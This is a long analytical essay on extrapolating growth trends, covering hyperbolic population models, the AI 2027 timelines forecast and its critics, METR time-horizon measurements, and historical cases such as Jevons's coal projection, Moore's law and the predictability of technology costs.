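The workforce grows at the rate s·A. More workers produce more ideas, which raise A, so the workforce grows faster still. If the workers were people instead of machines, the number of children they chose to have would limit the workforce's growth rate.

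The argument depends on AI replacing people almost completely. If some essential work still needs people or depends on slow physical processes, it will hold back the rest of the economy no matter how many AI systems there are. The difficulty of finding new ideas may also grow faster than the AI workforce. Davidson considered explosive growth this century plausible but far from certain. His case draws on economic theory as well as the historical curve, so it does not fail if the ancient data are wrong. Without those data, however, there is much less evidence that the feedback ever worked as the models assume.

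### The dispute over ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that estimates of premodern population and output, which involve a great deal of guesswork, are too unreliable to support a hyperbola. In his view, they cannot show whether growth sped up smoothly over thousands of years or mainly jumped with the adoption of agriculture and again with the Industrial Revolution.

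Many of the models also use the same population figures. Kremer took his estimates for 10,000 BC to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The estimates for dates after 200 BC are based mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and the earlier ones on archaeology. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, took his population figures from Kremer, and DeLong (1998) used similar ones to estimate world output.

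The output figures add little evidence independent of the population figures. DeLong found a linear relation between population growth and output per person, which Hanson considers valid for roughly 1850 to 1950. DeLong used it to estimate earlier output from population growth, so errors in the estimates of ancient population growth also cause errors in the estimates of ancient output. The relation also may not have held in earlier societies.

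An error in one ancient population figure can greatly change the date at which the two-point formula predicts infinite population. With Kremer's figure of 170 million for AD 1 and the population in 1960, the formula gives 2077. If the AD 1 population was half as large, the date moves to 2017, and if it was twice as large, to 2209. A factor of two is a larger error than most historians would expect for AD 1, but not for much earlier dates.

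Kremer had anticipated part of this criticism. He pointed out that random errors would tend to hide the relation he was looking for, in which larger populations grow faster. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth over the next period looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. He also argued that even a large percentage error hardly matters when growth was so close to zero. Population clearly grew far more slowly in the Stone Age than in 1960. He repeated the analysis with three other sets of estimates and found the same relation in all of them.

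These replies give good reason to think that growth sped up over the long run. Hyperbolic growth also requires the growth rate to rise in proportion to population. In Kremer's equation, the average growth rate over a period equals a times the average population, so dividing the growth rate by the population should give the same number for every period. The table shows this ratio for Kremer's own figures.

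| Period | Average population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 20 | 0.037% | 1.8% |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 270 | 0.073% | 0.27% |
| 1600 to 1960 | 1,050 | 0.48% | 0.45% |

Growth sped up from each period to the next, but unevenly. Between the first two periods, the average population rose 13-fold while growth only doubled. Between the last two, population rose fourfold and growth more than sixfold. This pattern looks more like Garfinkel's jumps than a smooth hyperbola, although wars and plagues, including the Mongol conquests and the Black Death in the middle period, explain some of it.

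In his strongest reply, Kremer compares isolated regions instead of using the ancient time series. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further. As predicted, by 1500 the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the chance of the four regions still inhabited ranking in this order would be 1 in 24.

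That is good evidence for a link between population and technology, though the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. It is weaker support for the equation. To match the Old World's rise in population density from 10,000 BC to 1500, Kremer had to set *a* at more than six times his estimate from the time series. Even then, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimated 0.36.

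Better data would narrow the dispute but might not settle the forecast. Pielke, in *What Demographic Prediction Can and Cannot Achieve*, reports that the choice of model accounts for nearly all the variation in long-run population projections, and that different kinds of model can differ by tens of billions of people for 2075. Those projections start from modern censuses, which are far better than anything available for AD 1. For economic growth, the current growth rate implies a takeoff date if growth follows a hyperbola, but not if it speeds up in a series of jumps. On a hyperbola with B equal to 1, growth of 3 percent a year implies that output becomes infinite in 33 years. With jumps, growth could stay at 3 percent for decades or centuries before the next jump.

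## Forecasts in which each step takes less time than the last

A forecaster can also build in acceleration by calculating the length of each step from the length of the one before. The American historian Henry Adams did this in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 and later printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided the history of thought into a religious, a mechanical, an electric and an ethereal phase. He supposed, by analogy with a law of electricity, that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's.

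Adams dated the mechanical phase from 1600, the age of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, to 1900. Under his rule, the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. The square root of 300 is 17.3, which he rounded to seventeen and a half, so the electric phase would end in 1917. The ethereal phase would then last about four years and "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. By the same rule, the religious phase before the mechanical one would have lasted 300², or 90,000, years.

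Henry Adams was unsure when the mechanical phase ended. He wrote that a physicist might say it ended in about 1870, when the dynamo appeared, or might insist on waiting another fifty or a hundred years. The table shows the forecast for each of these dates.

| End of mechanical phase | Its length (years) | End of electric phase | End of ethereal phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 270 | 1886 | 1890 |
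| 1900 | 300 | 1917 | 1921 |
| 1950 | 350 | 1969 | 1973 |
| 2000 | 400 | 2020 | 2024 |

For the last case Adams gave "about 2025", which is approximately right. He called the extra century's effect on the last term negligible, and it does lengthen the ethereal phase only from 4.2 years to 4.5. But the end of the series moves by 103 years, 100 of them because the countdown starts a century later. If the countdown starts in 1870, thought would have reached its limit more than eighteen years before Adams finished the essay.

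A worse problem is that the rule's result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is three centuries, and the square root of three is 1.73, so a historian who counts in centuries gets an electric phase of 173 years that ends in 2073. Counting in months gives a phase of 60 months that ends in 1905. The phases also never become shorter than one year when counted in years. After the four years of the ethereal phase, the next square roots are 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years. The series ends in 1921 only because Adams listed no fifth phase. He meant the numbers as an illustration and left it to physicists to supply better ones.

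### Doublings that shrink by a tenth

Both problems disappear if each step takes a fixed percentage less time than the last. The AI Futures Project used this rule in the research behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and uses so little computing power that the company could run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5 percent of its total.

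The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80 percent success. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months as of March 2025. Lifland gave a 45 percent probability to each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before, 45 percent to a constant doubling time, and 10 percent to each doubling taking 10 percent longer. Jurkovic gave the same three cases 40, 50 and 10 percent.

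If the first doubling takes a time D, then N shrinking doublings take

S = D + 0.9·D + 0.9²·D + … + 0.9^(N−1)·D.

Multiplying this by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except the first and last terms, which leaves 0.1·S = D − 0.9^N·D, or

S = D·(1 − 0.9^N)/0.1.

If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, N doublings take a total of S = 10·D·(1 − 0.9^N). As N grows, 0.9^N falls towards zero, so S approaches 10·D without reaching it. Ten doublings take 6.5 times D, twenty take 8.8 times and forty take 9.9 times. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, so the same numbers of doublings would take 10, 20 and 40 times D.

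If D is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028. The curve is hyperbolic, like those fitted to world population, and its growth rate is proportional to the horizon raised to the power 0.15.

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed widely about the threshold, the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central estimate was 10 working years (20,000 hours), and Jurkovic's was a month and a half (about 250 hours). The table shows how much this difference matters on each curve. It leaves out the rest of the model, including the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap enough.

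| Starting level | Threshold | Doublings | Months, exponential | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 0.9 seconds | 20,000 hours | 26.3 | 118 | 42 |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. The exponential curve takes 28 months to get from the lower one to the higher one, while the curve whose steps get shorter takes less than 8. Starting a thousand times lower delays the exponential forecast by 45 months and the other by 5.

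The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends instead on the first doubling time and on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80 percent interval for the first doubling time ran from 2.5 to 9 months, which puts that date between April 2027 and September 2032. The next table keeps the first doubling time at 4.5 months and the threshold at 20,000 hours, and varies the rate at which doubling times shrink.

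| Each doubling, compared with the last | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 168 | never |
| Equally long | 73 | never |
| 5% shorter | 51 | 90 |
| 8% shorter | 42 | 56 |
| 10% shorter | 37 | 45 |
| 15% shorter | 28 | 30 |

The group meant the curve on *AI 2027*'s best-known chart to use 15 percent instead of the model's 10, but later found that a coding error had produced a curve that matched neither.

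### A starting level that drops out

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the starting level does not affect when the curve with shrinking steps becomes infinite, so a forecaster could start from a nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years, and still get superhuman coders before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

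Lowering the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds adds almost 36 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, that should delay every forecast date by more than 13 years. The median date, originally 2027, did move later, probably because about half of the simulated futures had a constant doubling time. The peak of the distribution barely moved because it came from the futures in which each doubling took less time than the last.

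Lifland replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting level should also lengthen the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as horizons get longer, an AI with a much shorter horizon is on an earlier and slower part of the same curve. On this reading, if the starting level were ten doublings below 15 minutes, or about a thousand times lower, the first doubling would take about 13 months instead of 4.5. Reaching 15 minutes would delay the forecast by 84 months, almost twice as long as on an exponential.

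How a forecast should treat a lower starting level depends on why it is lower. Lifland's answer is correct if AI really is a thousand times weaker. But if METR's tasks exaggerate every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time is still 4.5 months, and the forecaster has no reason to move to a slower part of the curve. Then titotal's objection holds, and even a large error in the level hardly changes the date.

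Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work. He raised this to 10 years on METR's scale, mainly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people METR timed were not top experts. This twentyfold increase adds 19 months to the exponential forecast but less than 5 to the forecast in which each step takes less time than the last. A forecaster who accepts that the steps get shorter can therefore concede most of the criticism of METR's tasks without changing the predicted date much.

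titotal also objected that the model treated the 10 percent as certain and gave no reason for choosing it. To show how little the data constrain such a choice, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well. By 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Lifland and his colleagues agreed that many different curves fit the data, and said that they relied more on conceptual arguments for the shrinkage than on the recent measurements.

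### How the forecast changed

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. His median forecast for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which added 13 months. Making shrinking doubling times more likely at longer horizons added another five. In the revised model, only a quarter of the simulations begin with shrinking doubling times, and the others can switch to them later. Allowing for uncertainty in the rate of shrinkage added one month to the median.

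A programming error accounted for a further nine months. In the model, AI's speed-up of algorithmic research rose on the way to a superhuman coder, from 1.1 times the unassisted pace to 8.5 times on Lifland's estimate. Halfway there, the speed-up should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. After all the corrections, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was November 2029, and his probability of one by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

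In December 2025, the group replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model forecasts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models did, largely because it projects less help from AI in research before that point. Each doubling of the horizon still takes less than the last, but the model measures this in effective compute instead of months, so a slowdown in computing power or research also slows the horizon's growth. While the model was in preparation, Lifland's central estimate was that each doubling would be 8 percent smaller than the last.

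That number alone can still move the forecast by two decades. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects to this sensitivity and offers an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33. The simpler model predicts a later milestone, the automation of nearly all AI research and development, in about 2032. Having fewer parameters makes the model easier to check but doesn't add support for its assumptions.

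### Whether longer tasks get easier to master

One argument that each doubling should take less time than the last is that longer tasks require fewer new skills. Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that for people, the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one day to two. Someone who can run a month-long project already knows how to plan, divide up the work and notice when something has gone wrong, and a two-month project mostly uses the same skills. Elsewhere, *AI 2027* includes a guess that going from a week to a year might be twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each of those steps is between five and six doublings, so if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the second step would take a little under 60 percent as long as the first, which roughly matches the guess.

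titotal doubted that this holds for people and doubted it even more for AI. An amateur can often complete a week-long programming job by following tutorials, whereas a year-long one needs someone with years of experience. AI models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves noted that the argument might not transfer to AI, which had relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

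The improvements also become implausibly fast late on the curve. titotal calculated that the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, and the formula gives the same result. A company would gain hardly any computing power, data or staff in those weeks, so it is hard to see what would make the AI so much more reliable on the longer tasks.

A more abstract argument is that exponential growth never reaches infinity. METR defines the length of a task by how long people take, so an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible, the doublings must take less time at some point. Lifland and Jurkovic had doubts about this in their original forecast. METR grades an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person would, so if success keeps becoming rarer as tasks get longer, the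 horizon stays finite even for an AI that outperforms everyone. Lifland later came to think an infinite horizon was more likely than not.

Even if he is right, the argument doesn't show when doubling times begin to shrink. Lifland's intuition was that the shrinkage would become substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, and he conceded that a constant 10 percent reduction per doubling is too aggressive at short horizons. If each doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches a working week, and each one after that takes 10 percent less time than the last, going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes 60 months instead of 37. That moves the date from the spring of 2028 to the spring of 2030.

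On some tasks, the time between doublings of the horizon may already be shrinking. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues this for large software projects whose results are easy to check. If an AI can keep noticing and recovering from its mistakes, it can continue almost indefinitely, and beyond some point each doubling comes more easily than the last. On many other tasks, according to the same piece, AI systems still show poor judgement and have trouble recognising their errors.

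A small calculation shows what this mechanism requires. Suppose an AI makes a potentially fatal mistake with probability p in each hour of work, and catches a share q of those mistakes in time. When p is small, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is about

H = 0.69 / (p·(1 − q)).

If p is 5 percent, the horizon is 14 hours when the AI catches none of its mistakes, 28 hours when it catches half and 139 hours when it catches nine in ten. The horizon becomes infinite only when the AI catches all of them. If the share of mistakes it catches rises by a fixed number of percentage points a year, each doubling of the horizon takes half as long as the one before. If developers instead halve the share of uncaught mistakes in every period, the horizon doubles each time, which is ordinary exponential growth. Error recovery therefore makes very long horizons possible but does not guarantee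 that each doubling will take less time than the last.

### When the feedback sustains itself

The other argument is that AI speeds up the research that improves it. *AI 2027*'s model included this separately from the 10 percent, so even its "exponential" case grew faster than an exponential in calendar time. titotal suspected some double counting. If AI assistance already contributed to the fast progress of 2024 and 2025, a forecaster who starts from the recent doubling time and then adds a speed-up from AI assistance counts part of that speed-up twice.

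Whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on two opposing effects. Each time AI software doubles in efficiency, AI systems become better researchers, which multiplies the effective research effort by 2^m. The remaining improvements also become harder to find, so that keeping up the same pace requires 2^β times as much effort. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(β − m)

times as long as the last. If m is larger than β, doublings keep getting shorter without any further increase in staff or computing power. If m equals β, growth is exponential, and if m is smaller, progress slows down unless people keep adding resources. For each doubling to be 10 percent shorter than the last, m has to exceed β by 0.15.

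The December model includes a version of this condition for research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. With Lifland's parameters, there is a 38 percent chance that improvements in taste alone are enough to sustain the acceleration. In the median simulation, superintelligence arrives five years after coding is fully automated. Lifland's overall estimate, which also accounts for factors outside the model, is two years.

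Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself still raises the pace. Suppose that people and computing power increase research effort at a steady rate g. Progress settles at the rate s at which effort just keeps up with the growing difficulty, so g + m·s = β·s. This gives s = g/(β − m), compared with g/β if AI did not help. The feedback therefore multiplies the pace by

1 / (1 − m/β).

If m is a tenth of β, progress is 11 percent faster than without the feedback. If m is half of β, progress is twice as fast but stays at that pace. A company could thus see a large speed-up from AI and still be well short of runaway acceleration.

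Naam thinks the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means the size of m, then m is now between a tenth and a fifth of β, and AI is speeding up progress by 11 to 25 percent.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests stronger feedback than Naam's range does. If the company's pace has risen 1.9-fold and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.6. In the formula this makes m almost 0.4 times β, so the feedback would have to be about 2.6 times stronger for growth to sustain itself. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3, and the feedback would then have to be 5.4 or 1.9 times stronger, respectively. The 5.4 figure is within Naam's range, and growth is not self-sustaining in any of the three cases.

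This calculation depends on two uncertain estimates from METR, and the formula also assumes that the pace has settled. If the pace is still rising in response to the latest models, the feedback is stronger than these figures imply. The value of m may also change, since AI that can do every part of a research project may help far more than AI that leaves the slowest part to people.

If doubling times are already shrinking, for either reason, capability measures should show it. Naam's rule is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. By that rule, if each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, the ECI trend would have steepened gradually from about 11 points a year in September 2024 to about 18 in June 2026, averaging about 16 since GPT-5's release in August 2025. Record-setting scores have risen by 16.7 points a year since that release, which fits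 this pattern well. But with so few models, the same scores also fit Epoch AI's straight line of 14 points a year, which implies a constant doubling time.

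## How earlier extrapolations of technology turned out

Many forecasts that extended technology trends have now passed their target dates. Some of the trends stopped, some continued at a different rate, and some continued past the point where experts expected them to level off.

### British coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons asked in *The Coal Question* (1865) how long Britain's coal could sustain its industrial growth. He had actual output figures only from 1854 onwards, which showed growth of about 3.7 percent a year. He rounded this down to 3.5 percent and projected it forward a century from 1861, when output was 83.6 million tons.

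The table compares his curve with what British mines produced. The figure for 1895 to 1904 comes from the editor's notes to the book's 1906 edition, and the 1913 figure comes from Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019). The 1961 figure is a minister's estimate in Hansard (1961), the record of Parliament.

| Year | Curve at 3.5 percent (million tons) | Actual output (million tons) | Curve divided by actual |
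|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 1 |
| 1895–1904, average | 315 | 214 | 1.5 |
| 1913 | 500 | 287 | 1.7 |
| 1961 | 2,607 | just under 190 | 14 |

British coal consumption in 1961 was also 190 million tons, according to Hansard (1962). Oil had replaced some of the coal, but all the fuel the country used that year was equivalent to only 264 million tons of coal, about a tenth of the figure on the curve.

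Jevons extended Britain's coal consumption to 2,607 million tons a year to show that growth at 3.5 percent could not last, and he called the amounts imaginary. At that rate, the country would have burned more than 100 billion tons in total by 1970, while the best estimate of all the coal within 4,000 feet of the surface was 83 billion. Jevons himself guessed that consumption would probably triple or quadruple within half a century. Output peaked in 1913, 52 years after his starting date, at 3.4 times the 1861 level. Two Royal Commissions nevertheless treated the curve as his forecast and dismissed his argument because that forecast had failed.

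Jevons's growth rate of 3.5 percent a year matched the previous sixty years, when coal consumption had risen eightfold, yet growth slowed noticeably within twenty years of his book. The 1906 editor, A. W. Flux, suggested that coal use had grown unusually fast while industry was adopting the steam engine, and more slowly once steam was the general source of power. This pattern is an S-curve, although Jevons expected the slowdown to come from deeper mines and more expensive coal.

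Assuming that growth would keep slowing was no more accurate. Growth fell from 3.9 percent a year to 2.6 and then 1.8 over three successive decades, dropping by about a third each time. The engineer R. Price-Williams gave both commissions elaborate tables that assumed such a decline would continue. If growth had kept falling by a third every decade, output would have levelled off at about 245 million tons. Instead, growth rose to 2.2 percent a year, and output passed that level before 1913. Flux preferred to assume steady growth of 2 percent a year, which gives about 710 million tons for 1961, almost four times the actual figure. Like Jevons, he used his curve to argue that growth had to slow.

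### Moore's two forecasts

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who then ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. He observed that this number had doubled about every year, and he expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years and reach 65,000 in 1975. According to EEJournal, his graph had only five data points.

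Moore's starting level was slightly inconsistent. The article gives the best number for 1965 as 50, and ten doublings of 50 give 51,200. Reaching 65,000 requires a start of about 64, the 1965 value on a line that starts with a single transistor in 1959. At one doubling a year, the discrepancy amounts to only four months of growth. The growth rate was also a little too high. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the decade instead of ten, so his forecast was too high by a factor of two, or one year early.

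Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, explained why the pace would slow. He attributed the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 to three causes. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let engineers fit 32 times as much into the same area. Together these made a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100 for what he called "circuit and device cleverness", mainly ways of wasting less of the surface. Moore thought such cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four.

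The other two causes showed no sign of weakening. On their own they had raised the number of components 640-fold in 16 years, a doubling every 21 months. Moore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s. The Computer History Museum's *1965* adds that his newer data included more microprocessors, which packed components less densely than memory chips. Past component counts alone would have supported a forecast of another decade of yearly doubling, but Moore anticipated the slowdown because he knew what had caused the growth and which cause was running out.

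People often credit Moore's first forecast, of yearly doubling, with the success of his second, of doubling every two years. The Indian Express, for example, describes Moore's law as a yearly doubling that held for more than 50 years. Fifty yearly doublings would multiply the number of components by about 10^15. Ten years of yearly doubling followed by forty years of doubling every two years would multiply it by about 10^9, which is about a million times smaller.

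### Solar and nuclear power

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted in its *World Energy Outlook* that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing at about the same rate. Such errors grow quickly. If installations grow by 25 percent a year and a forecast holds them at their latest level, the actual figure is about three times the forecast after five years and about nine times after ten.

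If the forecast is repeated every year, it will eventually be right, but the repetition does not make it more credible. According to the essay, the United Nations kept expecting South Korea's long fall in birth rates to end, and the rate may finally have levelled off last year.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that for several decades experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into practical use in the late 1950s. Nuclear electricity then became two or three times as expensive, while the price of a solar module fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

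### Technology costs as a random walk

Individual cases cannot show how often trends hold, since people tend to remember the most striking ones. Farmer and Lafond therefore tested one simple forecasting method on many technologies at once. They treated the cost of each as a random walk with drift,

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock of typical size K. A shock is permanent in this model, because the next year's change starts from wherever the cost has ended up. An ordinary trend line assumes the opposite, that the cost will return to the line.

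To forecast, they took the average of the last m yearly changes as the drift and added it once for each future year, starting from the latest cost. In that average the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

estimated drift = (latest y − y of m years earlier) / m.

The growth rate therefore depends only on the first and last costs in the window.

The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. Each of the next τ years brings a new shock, and together these add τ·K² to the average squared error. The estimated drift is also off, with an average squared error of K²/m. The forecast uses that estimate τ times, so squaring the result adds τ²·K²/m. In total,

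average squared error = K²·(τ + τ²/m).

Over short horizons the shocks cause most of the error, but beyond m years the error in the estimated drift matters more. More past data reduces the drift error, but no amount of data removes the error from the shocks. The table gives the typical error for K = 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's value for solar modules, as the factor by which the actual cost is above or below the forecast.

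| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 15 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

These figures assume that K is known. Estimating K from the same data multiplies the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five past changes and 1.07 for 33.

Farmer and Lafond use the price of solar modules in 2030 as an example. Modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and over the previous 33 years the logarithm of the price had drifted by −0.10 a year, which is a fall of about 10 percent. Seventeen more years at that rate give a price of 0.82·e^(−1.7), or 15 cents. The typical error in the logarithm is 0.15·√(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76, so a range of two typical errors in each direction runs from 3 to 69 cents. The forecast implies a chance of about 1 percent that modules will cost more in 2030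 than in 2013.

Real costs are less predictable than that, because a year of unusually fast or slow change tends to be followed by a similar one. After allowing for this, Farmer and Lafond put the chance of a higher price at about 5 percent. Their formula gives a wider range, from 2 cents to $1.18.

### How well the method worked

Farmer and Lafond used hindcasting, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves. They forecast later values from earlier ones and checked the results. Each forecast used five past changes, and 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. The simple version of the formula understated the squared errors by about half, while the version that lets shocks persist into the next year matched them well.

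Two of Farmer and Lafond's results are relevant to disputes about AI trends. Their forecasts of technology costs grew more accurate as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test properly. This supports METR's long-run fit over the one that starts in 2024, though cost series that span decades may be steadier than six years of data on AI models. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, but few series were long enough to test this.

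They also found that starting from the latest cost gives better forecasts on average than starting from a fitted line, especially over short horizons. METR started its forecast of month-long tasks from the fitted line. Either choice can be right, depending on why the latest point is off the line. If a company has found a cheaper way to make something, the cost stays low, but if one model's time horizon came out high because of a lucky set of tasks, the next measurement will probably be closer to the line.

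### Time or experience

An exponential decline over time is only one possible rule for how costs fall. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such rules on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, predicted costs most accurately. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, generalized to mean any exponential fall in cost over time, was nearly as accurate, with slightly larger errors at long horizons.

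Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production. If x grows like e^(gt), cost falls like e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. For example, if each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20 percent and cumulative production doubles every three years, both laws give a fall of 7.2 percent a year. If the doubling time then lengthens to six years, Wright's law gives 3.7 percent, while Moore's law still gives 7.2 percent.

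Few cases in the data distinguish Moore's law, under which costs fall exponentially with time, from Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws nearly always erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Past costs are therefore weak evidence about whether progress would continue if people stopped expanding production.

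The economist William Nordhaus's rule, which combined both laws, did worst. It fitted past costs well, but its errors in predicting later costs were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

Nagy and colleagues also forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels, using data up to 2009. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11. The range widens from a factor of two either way in 2020 to a factor of about five in 2030. Their forecast started from the fitted line, which was below recent prices, so it showed a sudden drop in the first year.

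### The record on AI so far

AI forecasts have had much less time to succeed or fail. METR's time horizon is the cleanest test, because METR published two growth rates in 2025 and has measured many models since. The table starts from o3's horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025, measured on the enlarged task suite. It compares the paper's long-run doubling time of 207 days with the three-month doubling time estimated from 2024 models alone.

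| Model | Days after o3 | Forecast, doubling every 207 days | Forecast, doubling every 3 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 113 | 2.9 hours | 4.8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | 4.2 hours | 11 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 295 | 5.4 hours | 19 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 356 | 6.6 hours | 30 hours | at least 16 hours |

All four results lie between the two forecasts, and a doubling time of about four months would have come close to the last two. After almost a year, the forecast based on the long-run rate was too low by a factor of at least 2.4. It put 16 hours in late December 2026, more than eight months after Claude Mythos Preview reached that level. The forecast based on the three-month rate was too high by up to a factor of two, but the intervals around the last two measurements are wide enough to include it, so it may have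 been more accurate than it looks.

Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that a miss by a factor of 2.4 is ordinary. They found that technologies that improve faster are also less predictable, with K rising by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement on the logarithmic scale. METR's long-run rate is 1.22 units a year, which would give a K of about 0.95. With six years of past data, the typical error one year ahead is then a factor of 2.8. The comparison is rough, because Farmer and Lafond's data concern costs and their fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved by only 0.84 units a year. Still, it suggests that the long-run forecast could have missed by a factor of 2.4 without any change in the underlying trend.

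Sceptics who fitted an S-curve to METR's data predicted too little growth. Claude Mythos Preview reached three times the curve's ceiling, even after adjustment for the enlarged task suite. Extrapolating OpenAI's 2018 compute trend, by contrast, gave a figure at least 700 times too high.

*AI 2027* also overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and judged that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. A later grading put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. An event the scenario placed two years ahead would take about 37 months to arrive at 65 percent of the predicted pace, or about 27 to 34 months at 70 to 90 percent.

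On the time horizon alone, how accurate the group's forecast looks depends on the date checked. At 80 percent success, the group's curve in which each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last gives a little under an hour for late November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 managed 27 minutes. For April 2026 it gives a little over two hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached four. The curve was about double the measured value at the first date and only a little over half of it less than five months later. METR changed its task suite between the two dates, which may explain part of the swing.

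Other AI forecasts are hard to score. METR's researchers gave The Indian Express estimates ranging from less than 1 percent to around 10 percent for the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI models build ever better successors, would start in 2026. If none starts, that will be only weak evidence for the lower estimates, because a forecaster who said 1 percent gave that outcome a 99 percent chance and one who said 10 percent still gave it a 90 percent chance.

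### Which trends people remember

Even the systematic tests leave out some failures. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14 percent a year in their data. They reasonably wanted to study technologies that were improving, but they chose them using each technology's whole history. A forecaster in the 1970s could not have known that nuclear power would be excluded.

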